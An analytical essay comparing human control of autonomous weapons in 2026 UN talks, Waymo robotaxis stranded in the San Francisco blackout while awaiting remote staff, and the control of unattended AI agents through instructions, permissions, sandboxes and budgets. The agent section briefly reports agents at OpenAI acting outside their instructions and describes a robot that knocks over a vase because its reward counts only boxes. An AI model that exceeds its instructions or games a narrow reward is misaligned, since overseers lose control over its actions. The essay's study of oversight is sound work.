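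The table shows the chair's draft as it stood that week, before the final changes, and some of the objections. Both come from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), so the wording may not be exact.

| Subject | Draft under debate | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | People exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the expected effects that the attack will be lawful | Norway: one decision before activation is not always enough. Israel: this could require a human decision for every use |
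| Targets | People can limit the types of target | ICRC: allow only objects that are military by nature |
| Duration and area | People can limit both | China: remove both limits |
| Number of attacks | Removed from the draft | Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC: put it back |
| Changes to the weapon's settings | Only if a person makes or authorises them | Israel: forbid only changes that would break the law |
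| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon | China: build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", since some small weapons switch off when disconnected |

A week after the talks, in den Bosch presented the adopted report to governments. He says in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report requires control and human judgment, specifies how people exercise them and includes measures for doing so.

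Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Those last four requirements had also been missing in January, when Human Rights Watch objected to their removal in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), but they had returned by July. In den Bosch's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects.

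On the last evening, Türkiye said for the record that, as it reads the report, constant direct control isn't required and a weapon may act by itself within mission limits that a person authorised beforehand. Other governments are free to interpret the report differently.

### Whether one decision is enough

Few delegations asked for live control of every autonomous weapon. The ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. "Indirect" control in these talks covers everything people do beforehand, from designing a weapon to planning one mission. Norway and Pakistan wanted a stronger text but agreed that control need not be constant. The main dispute was about what happens when circumstances change after activation.

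Norway argued that a decision before activation is only sometimes enough. Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and Norway reads this as a duty to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that nobody could do this with an air-defence system that has seconds to respond. Norway replied that people would need the capacity only when the law required a judgment.

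This reply still leaves a problem for a weapon out of contact, because if the law requires a new judgment in the third hour of a search, nobody can pass it on to the weapon. Under Norway's interpretation, a commander would have to plan a mission that was unlikely to require a new judgment, for example a short one or one in an empty area.

The United States wants a standard that depends more on the commander's conduct. In March 2026 its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, identifies three recurring American arguments. The first is that existing law already requires judgment in distinguishing civilians, weighing harm to them and taking precautions. The second is that a fixed standard would put US forces at a disadvantage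 against enemies who ignore it. The third is that people remain accountable throughout a weapon's life, because they set the mission's limits and review the weapon before use.

On this view, people can build their judgment into automation. Pakistan's delegate welcomed an American proposal to give effect to human judgment through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use, but added that taking care is different from having the capacity to control a weapon. A commander may prepare an attack very carefully and still be unable to restrain the weapon.

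Russia sees no need for new restrictions and thinks each state should choose its own forms of control.

The ICRC partly agrees with the United States about existing law, which the ICRC says already prohibits some autonomous weapons altogether (ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025)). But it also wants new rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus becomes a target only while it carries soldiers, and it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC has the same concern about people, because a soldier may be wounded or surrendering.

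Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. The campaign may still accept some control set in advance. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, would permit some systems if their users understand them and control the time, duration and place of use. It would ban weapons that could change the conditions under which they apply force.

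The two sides agree more on the principle of control set in advance than on its limits. The ICRC's delegate acknowledged that there was no maximum area or duration even in the July measures that the ICRC wanted to keep. He argued that these measures were already a minimum and that governments should not treat them as optional. Israel and Canada considered them possible tools rather than obligations.

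### Missiles and hurried approvals

People accept many weapons that nobody can call back once fired. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no one can abort the attack. If a commander can lawfully fire a shell, it seems odd to object to an autonomous weapon only because no one can communicate with it. Finland added that an autonomous weapon may even be better in this respect, since its software can break off the attack.

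But whoever fires a shell or a missile has usually chosen a particular target and knows roughly when the weapon will hit it. Someone who launches a weapon like Harpy may not know what, where or when it will strike. Its software can break off an attack only for dangers that its designers programmed it to recognise and that its sensors can detect.

A stronger argument for pre-set control is that a decision someone has thought about for two days may be better than one made in a few seconds. The Lieber Institute's article describes reports that Israeli operators spent about twenty seconds on each person in Gaza whom the Lavender system identified as a potential target. At that rate, one operator could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. If the reported 10% error rate applied, 144 of those approvals would be mistakes.

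A planner with two days could check how often the software makes errors, consult a lawyer and choose an hour when the streets are usually empty. But the planner would know only the type of target, while the operator at least had a particular person to check. Planners under pressure can also approve a mission in twenty seconds. The Lavender reports are good evidence that live approval can be almost worthless, but they don't show whether control set in advance would have been better.

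### How a judgment goes stale

A commander's judgment becomes less reliable as time passes, and it is possible to estimate how quickly. Suppose an area has no civilians in it when a commander activates a weapon, and civilians enter at random, on average once every two hours. The chance that none has come is

e^(−time since activation ÷ average time between arrivals).

After 10 minutes this is e^(−10/120), or about 92%. It falls to 61% after an hour, 37% after two hours and 5% after six, by which time the commander's belief that the area is empty is almost certainly out of date.

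If the weapon is equally likely to strike at any moment during the six hours, the chance that no civilian has come before the strike averages 32%. To keep the chance above 95% throughout the mission, a commander would have to limit it to about six minutes.

The calculation also allows a fairer comparison with missiles. The chance that no civilian has arrived is 99% for a missile that flies for one minute. For a cruise missile that flies for half an hour, it is 78%, lower than for a drone with a ten-minute limit. At least for this risk, the length of time matters more than whether people call the weapon autonomous.

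Real arrivals are rarely random. When a curfew ends, a whole town may go out at once, so a commander who knows the local timetable can make a much better estimate than the formula gives. Civilians who enter an area may also leave again or stay far from the target. The 5% figure therefore measures how long the original judgment remains true, and does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of killing someone.

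### Three kinds of control measure

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, divided control measures into three kinds:

- Controls on the weapon limit its types of target, the area and duration of its operation, and its effects. They can include self-deactivation.
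- Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for example with barriers and warnings, or restrict its use to places where there are none.
- Controls through human–machine interaction allow people to supervise the weapon and intervene. They also include training people to understand it.

Without a communications link, people can't supervise the weapon or intervene, but the other measures can continue. A guard at a roadblock can still turn a car back even if nobody can communicate with the weapon. Soldiers watching a marked minefield do something similar.

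In the earlier example, a time limit reduces the time since activation, while barriers lengthen the average time between arrivals. With a one-hour limit, the chance that no civilian has arrived rises from 5% to 61%. If barriers reduce arrivals to an average of one every 20 hours, the chance after six hours is 74%. With both measures, it is 95%.

A smaller area also helps, but less than the reduction in size suggests. If civilians cross a district in random directions, the number who enter the area depends on the length of its boundary. Halving each side of a square area quarters its size but only halves the number who enter. The chance that no civilian has entered after six hours rises only from 5% to 22%.

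### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) suggested an "advance control directive", a formal way to authorise an autonomous weapon's actions beforehand. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. Devitt had in mind both operations too fast for anyone to follow and operations so slow that nobody could stay well informed throughout.

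A directive for a radar-hunting drone might specify one type of radar, a search area, a two-hour period and a rule to break off if the drone detects people nearby. The commander could take advice while writing it. Afterwards, investigators could compare what the drone did with what the directive allowed.

Like a medical care directive, a control directive lets someone make a difficult decision calmly, before a time when they will be unable to make it. Either document can become outdated if circumstances change. A patient can revoke a care directive until they lose the capacity to decide, and a commander can withdraw a control directive until the weapon can no longer be reached.

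The analogy fails because a patient decides about their own body, whereas the people near a weapon's target have not agreed to the risk. A commander's signature can show who accepted that risk, but it can't give consent for the people who bear it.

The comparison with a medical directive also fails because a doctor and a weapon carry out instructions differently. A doctor sees the patient's present condition and can ask relatives what the patient would have wanted, so may notice if the directive doesn't fit. A weapon applies its instructions to whatever its sensors detect, and its designers may not have given it any way to recognise that a situation is new. The instructions can include holding fire in doubtful situations, but this works only if the software can identify them.

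### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead proposed two conditions for such control, neither of which mentions a communication link.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

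An automatic contact mine fails the tracking condition badly because it reacts to a fishing boat the same way it reacts to a warship. Harpy does better because its target profile is narrower, but it would still attack a radar beside a school, even though the school is a strong moral reason not to. A weapon with a camera might detect the children and break off the attack, which would bring it closer to meeting the condition without any contact with its operator.

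A weapon out of contact can therefore meet the tracking condition, but whether it does depends on how many of the relevant reasons people anticipated and its sensors can detect. People can reduce the number of reasons it has to detect by using it somewhere simpler, such as at sea far from shipping routes, where there are no schools. The same weapon could meet the condition there for an hour but fail it in a city.

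Tracing is easier to achieve before launch. A commander who has trained with the weapon, knows its error rates and understands the mission can satisfy the condition even if the link fails soon after launch. An officer who knows only the maker's advertised success rate probably can't. The removal of predictability and explainability from the Geneva report matters here because people can hardly take responsibility for effects they cannot anticipate.

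The two conditions can also conflict. Software that learns may respond to more of the relevant reasons than fixed rules do, which improves tracking, but tracing gets worse if nobody understands how the software will behave after learning. A live link doesn't guarantee either condition. An operator who approves a target every twenty seconds has little time to consider the reasons against a strike.

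### Who is answerable

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to search for enemy radars for six hours. In the fifth hour it destroys a radar that soldiers have moved next to a clinic, killing several patients. The table shows how each view applies to this case.

| View | Who answers for the deaths | Why |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The commander and operators, and those who designed or approved the weapon, each for their own part | Responsibility never passes to a machine |
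| ICRC | The people who planned and decided on the attack | They had to be able to limit its effects, and five hours may have been too long |
| Stop Killer Robots | Perhaps nobody in a meaningful sense, if the weapon was beyond meaningful human control | Accountability depends on control, so such weapons should be illegal |
| Devitt | The people who authorised the directive | They accepted its terms before the mission |
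| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Anyone who understood the weapon and their own responsibility for it | If there was no such person, the tracing condition was not met |

The American answer has the advantage of always leaving somebody responsible, but so many people can be responsible that it becomes hard to blame any of them. The designer can say that the weapon worked as intended, the official that it passed its review, and the commander that there was no clinic next to the radar when the weapon was activated. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) also insists that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful control.

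The law makes this harder. A war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, and the commander in this example had neither. Ukraine's delegate cited the standard of a "reasonable military commander", under which courts judge a decision by the information available at the time. This is fair to someone who has to act quickly, but when a weapon is out of contact, it could protect the commander from blame for everything that happened after activation, since no later information could have changed the attack.

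A better test would include the decision to let the weapon search for six hours. Investigators could ask what the commander knew about movement in the area, why a shorter mission would not have worked and what the weapon could do if it detected people. A commander who expected civilians to pass through every two hours and still chose a six-hour search would have a weak defence, even if the area was empty at activation.

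The state that launched the weapon is also responsible for any violation by its forces, whether or not a court convicts anyone. To establish a violation, investigators would need the mission's limits, the information available at activation and a record of what the weapon detected. An attack drone usually destroys that record when it explodes, unless it has already sent the data.

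## Driverless taxis in a city blackout: help that comes late

Unlike an attack drone whose signal is jammed, a driverless taxi usually keeps its link to remote staff, but they may be too busy to answer. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic signals went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at intersections and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could cross.

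### How the requests piled up

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the software may also request a "confirmation check" from a person before the car crosses. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that after sending a request, a car waits until someone answers, which usually happens promptly.

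Some signals failed as early as noon, but Waymo says its cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or call them back to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's cars also crossed over 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule seems to have worked in most cases. Problems arose when cars had to wait for a person before applying it.

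*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which prevented new trips but didn't move cars that were already stuck.

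Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure", not a software failure. But the instruction to wait for an answer was part of the cars' software. It had worked when few cars needed answers at once, and Waymo kept it as the fleet grew.

Poor connectivity may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks. According to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, a Waymo spokesperson said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Waymo later attributed the delays to the number of requests. It has not published how many cars were waiting for a busy person and how many for a working connection.

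### How remote assistance works

Aurora (2026), Waymo and five other American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who opened an investigation in February 2026. Most of them use remote assistance, in which a person advises the car's software but doesn't drive. It usually works like this:

1. The car meets a scene that its software can't interpret with confidence, such as a dark signal or an unusual road closure.
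2. The car sends a request. At Motional, staff can see the view from the car's outside cameras, along with the software's proposed plan.
3. At Waymo, a computer assigns the request to a free member of staff with training in that type of question.
4. That person answers the question, approves the plan or suggests a different path.
5. The car's software compares the advice with what its sensors now detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.

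In one of Waymo's examples, a staff member suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. The staff member did not have to notice the cyclist, because the car remained responsible for moving safely.

Waymo's arrangement is close to supervisory control, except that the car starts the exchange. Staff don't watch particular cars, and each worker returns to a shared pool after answering a question. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes seconds on average, and the software resolves most of its questions before anyone replies.

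Remote driving, by contrast, is teleoperation of a car. Tesla allows it as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo does not use remote driving, but its staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, they had done so only in training.

The table combines the letters with figures that the companies later gave Senator Edward J. Markey's staff and that his office published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

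| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Where the staff work | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 to the staff, 80 back to the car | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph |
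| Aurora (lorries) | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |

At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 3.4 metres during Waymo's 0.3-second round-trip communication delay within the United States and 5.6 metres during the half-second delay to staff abroad. Such delays would matter to someone steering the car remotely, as their own, longer delay did to the Lunokhod drivers. They matter far less when the car is stopped at a dark traffic signal, where using staff in the Philippines adds only a fifth of a second to a wait that may last minutes.

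Markey's office objects that staff abroad hold driving licences from the countries where they work, not American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them in the road rules where its cars operate and keeps the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States. Markey's office also cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. It is not known whether that worker was abroad.

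The school bus case also shows a limit to the car's own check. The software can reject a path that would hit a cyclist because the car's sensors detect the cyclist. But when a person has to explain a scene the software can't interpret, the software may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

### When forty people are too few

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time, half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts its fleet at 3,000 cars, so there was about one staff member for every 43 cars. This can work only if few cars need help at once. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help, so the figures below are assumptions.

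Suppose 800 cars each send a request once every 100 minutes, or 8 requests a minute in total. Forty staff who take 30 seconds over each request can answer 80 a minute, so they are busy only a tenth of the time. If the traffic signals then fail and each car sends a request every 10 minutes, the staff receive 80 requests a minute, the most they can answer.

When requests arrive at the normal rate, the staff could clear a backlog of 200 in under three minutes, because they can answer 72 more requests a minute than arrive. When 80 requests arrive a minute, the staff can only keep up with the new ones, so the backlog does not shrink.

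In practice, a waiting car sends no new requests, which stops the queue from growing without limit. Once the staff are busy all the time, the average wait, including the time it takes to answer, is

number of cars ÷ answers per minute − minutes of driving between requests.

If each car sends a request after every five minutes of driving, the wait is 800 ÷ 80 − 5, or 5 minutes. Each car then spends as long waiting as driving, so 400 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment.

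With eighty staff, the wait would fall to little more than the 30 seconds it takes to answer a request. Halving the number of requests would reduce it about as much with the original forty staff. Small changes in demand or staffing can therefore greatly change the wait when a team is near its limit.

Time spent in the queue counts towards the decision time in the time inequality. A person may need only 30 seconds to judge an intersection, but the car has to wait five minutes for the answer. A stopped car can usually wait that long safely, but a patient in an ambulance behind it may not.

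At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the staff's location "had no implications" for the outage and that Waymo could add staff as demand rose. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one supervisor was incredulous. Jain is probably right about location, because it adds little delay. His assurance about numbers is less convincing, because Waymo could already forecast demand by city and time of day. Such forecasts work well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

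### A safe stop in the wrong place

If a driverless car can't safely continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a safe, stable stop, typically at the side of the road. This is the road equivalent of a spacecraft's safe mode, and companies often use it as the fallback when a car loses its communication link. Waymo told Markey that its cars can keep driving without contact until they find a suitable place to pull over.

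Cars waiting at dark signals apparently had not started this fallback. A rule for link loss would not apply to a car whose link still worked, even though nobody was answering. A time limit on each request could cover both lost links and unanswered requests. After two minutes without an answer, for example, the car could look for somewhere to park. But if hundreds of cars did this, the nearest parking spaces might soon run out.

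A stop that protects one car's passengers can block a street. Suppose ten vehicles a minute use a lane and a car stops in it for five minutes. If nobody can get past, fifty vehicles collect behind it. At seven metres each, they form a queue 350 metres long, which may reach back to another intersection and block drivers who were not using that lane. Any other driverless cars in the queue may also send requests for help.

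Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that staff may need to free particular cars before others can move. This is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting.

Some cars needed a person to move them, in up to 64 cases by the city's calculation from Waymo's figures. Waymo says that count includes cars parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cases in which police or fire crews had moved a car, but city records show at least four. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both sides agreed at the March hearing that companies relied too much on first responders for this work.

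### One answer for a whole district

Waymo has since made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces their requests.

The main inefficiency was that staff had to answer nearly the same question for every car at every intersection. The regional mark lets Waymo settle much of that question once for the whole fleet. Cars can then act on the earlier decision without waiting for a person at each signal, so some live control becomes pre-set control.

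But fewer people will then check individual crossings. If someone marks the wrong area, or a signal starts working again before the mark is removed, many cars could act on the same wrong information, though they would still have their own sensors to correct it. Waymo declined to tell Markey how often staff advice changes what a car does, so outsiders can't judge how many mistakes the confirmation checks used to prevent.

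### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries, and says the suspected failure triggered safety stops.

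The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that stopped without pulling over, some in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides. Stopping at once may be right if a car can no longer steer reliably, but on a fast road it leaves passengers to choose between staying in a stationary car and walking through traffic.

Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) says centralised cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to such failures. This is plausible for Wuhan, where many cars stopped at about the same time, but the phrase "system failure" doesn't identify which system failed. In San Francisco the power cut came from outside the company, and most of the cars could still drive. Extra remote staff might have shortened the waits there, but they could have done little in Wuhan if the failure had disabled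 the cars or their link to the staff.

### Rules for remote staff

California has required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator since 2018. The link must report the car's location and status and let the operator talk to passengers. The rule does not ensure that an operator is free to answer.

California adopted broader rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close an area in an emergency, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* dates the emergency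 provisions to 1 July 2026.

The 30-second rule addresses one of the city's clearest complaints, that a city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The two-minute rule is less certain to help, because a company can send the order in time and still have cars stuck in a jam. The DMV's announcement also doesn't mention a limit on how long a car may wait for the company's remote staff, or a minimum number of staff for a given fleet.

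Companies must now explain how their cars reach a minimal risk condition. They must also report each immobilisation, meaning a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that companies must include in these reports whether several of their cars stopped at once. That should help regulators recognise a fleet-wide failure. But over 96% of the long stops in the blackout would not count as immobilisations, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

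San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. Its officials are thinking of a major earthquake, when many more streets might be blocked and people might have to evacuate. Waymo told the state commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission to address in its current review of the rules. Waymo's improvements may prevent the same failure in another power cut, but an exercise could reveal problems that its engineers haven't anticipated.

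Markey's investigation found no federal standards for remote assistance. Zoox must meet federal conditions on its remote staff, including training and reporting requirements, but these come from an exemption granted to that company. An outside auditor has checked Waymo's programme against a voluntary industry guide from 2023.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill to set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, transmission delay, and reporting. A limit on transmission delay would be useful for remote driving, but it would have done little to shorten the queue in San Francisco.

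## AI agents left to work alone: instructions written before the task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work towards a goal, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Waymo's cars waited in San Francisco because the people who could answer them were busy. Similarly, an agent working overnight may have a perfect connection to its user but get no answer because the user is asleep. If it asks a question at 1 a.m. and the user replies at 7, it has waited six hours, more than seven times the longest round trip for a radio signal to Mars. The user therefore has to settle most questions before going to bed.

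### How long agents run

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task the agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites METR figures that put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at about 55 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, is about 20 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of the later Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed four times in five has to give it shorter tasks than the 50% horizon suggests.

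A horizon also does not measure how long an agent runs, because an agent may need only minutes for a task that takes a person five hours. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic adds that METR tests agents without human interaction or real-world consequences.

In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its programming agent, most turns are short. A turn is the time the agent works before it hands back to the user, and Latent Space quotes a median of around 45 seconds. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people came back from holiday to more tightly defined work.

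Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. If each session had only ten turns, about 4,000 turns would fall in the longest 0.1%.

Users also approve fewer steps individually as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without such approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions do so in over 40% (over 50% according to Latent Space). But experienced users also interrupt the agent almost twice as often, so many of them seem to have switched from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in.

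According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a repost of Anthropic's report, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less help, although staff could also have been paying less attention.

Some projects last much longer than a single turn. In 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. If that engineer slept eight hours a night, the agents could have worked for 88 hours with nobody available. The 11-day figure doesn't show how often the engineer had to correct them.

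### Limits set before the agent starts

The simplest means of control is a written instruction, such as "update the tests but don't change the public website". An instruction can cover almost anything, but it works only if the model interprets it correctly and it is still in the text the model is processing. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the software around it may shorten or delete early messages. These can include the user's instructions, unless the software is designed to keep them.

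A permission list names the tools, files or commands an agent may use without asking. Ordinary software enforces the list, so it still applies when the model misreads an instruction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that people give an agent these permissions when they deploy it, and that actions differ in how far a mistake can spread. A single typed command can change thousands of files, which would take many mouse clicks, but the command usually leaves a clearer log.

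Permission to run code can make the other tool restrictions almost meaningless. An agent that may run any program can write one that deletes files, even if it may not use the file-deletion tool. People therefore also use a sandbox, which is a separate machine or a copy of the project with no route to anything else. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, lists sandboxing among the features of current coding agents, along with checkpoints, which let a user restore an earlier state. But if the agent's task is to send invoices, the sandbox has to let them through, so it can't stop the agent from sending an incorrect one.

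Budgets limit how many steps an agent takes, how long it runs or how much it spends. As with the timer on the CADRE rovers, the planning software can't extend them. A budget can stop an agent from repeating the same failed attempt all night. It does little to prevent a single harmful step, because an agent can delete an archive in one step while still well within its budget.

A user can also write rules on when the agent should stop and ask. Asking too often can defeat the purpose by causing "approval fatigue", which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. At night, even one question can halt the work until the user wakes. An agent that takes one step a minute and asks about every twentieth step would work for 20 minutes of an eight-hour night and wait for the rest. It would get more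 done if the rule let it write the question down and continue with any part of the task that doesn't depend on the answer.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for how much freedom to give an AI system in software security: the consequences of an action, whether anyone can reverse it, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. Reversibility is the easiest to turn into an instruction. A user can tell an agent to move files to another folder instead of deleting them, or to leave emails as drafts, and then decide in the morning what to delete or send.

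### A night with GenericAgent

In 2026, the developers of GenericAgent, a system that lets a language model operate a personal computer, published an account of one overnight session. The session began automatically after the user had been away for more than 30 minutes. Nobody gave the agent a task that night. A policy written beforehand allowed it to inspect the computer, write reports, create tools and do reversible maintenance. The policy prohibited it from publishing anything, making payments or making destructive changes to the system.

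Over more than 15 rounds of work, the agent checked which programs were using the network and found a stock-trading application occupying 939 ports and 509 megabytes of memory at 3 a.m. It counted the programs and services set to start automatically, visited technology websites and wrote a report on them, and found two known security flaws in one of the computer's 294 Python packages. It wrote four small programs for jobs like these, then corrected a mismatch in the names of its own history files.

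A policy that allows "reversible" maintenance leaves the agent to work out which actions are reversible, and that can depend on facts that only the user knows. For example, if the trading application had been about to place an order, closing it would have caused the user to miss a trade that restarting the program couldn't recover. The account doesn't mention any attempt to close it.

GenericAgent also has a routine for choosing what to do when it is idle. It scores each possible task from 1 to 10 on four measures and combines them:

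score = 0.3 × breadth + 0.2 × depth + 0.3 × usefulness + 0.2 × novelty.

Breadth is high if the agent has few skills of that kind, and depth is high if it often uses the skill. A task with scores of 8, 2, 6 and 5 gets 2.4 + 0.4 + 1.8 + 1.0, or 5.6. People fix the formula in advance, but the language model itself estimates usefulness and novelty, which make up half the weight.

An instruction might disappear from the system's memory. When the conversation becomes too long, the software deletes the oldest messages until the rest fill less than 60% of the space allowed. It then relies on a short note that it attaches to each new message. The note contains one-line summaries of the last 20 turns and a block of key facts that the agent maintains. If the agent left a restriction out of that block, it might no longer see the restriction. The developers reduce this risk by keeping a few hard constraints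 in an index that is always present.

The developers say the session stayed within its policy. They chose this session from more than 500 to demonstrate what the system can do, so it doesn't show how often such sessions go well.

Other agents have acted outside their instructions, including at OpenAI in July 2026. The company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. After another incident in September, it paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By pausing, the company exercised control at the point of activation, when people can still decide not to start.

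### Why instructions run out

An agent can follow every instruction and still do something its user would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compare this problem to an incomplete contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Contracts leave gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, some terms are too expensive to negotiate and write down, and others would be useless since no court could check whether the parties had kept them.

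In an example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on the boxes. A person hired to do the same job would walk around the vase, even if the employment contract didn't mention it. Law and custom fill the gap in the contract, and the worker knows that the employer doesn't want things broken along the way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that engineers need to build something similar for machines, so that a machine can fill gaps in its instructions from the rules and customs of the people around it.

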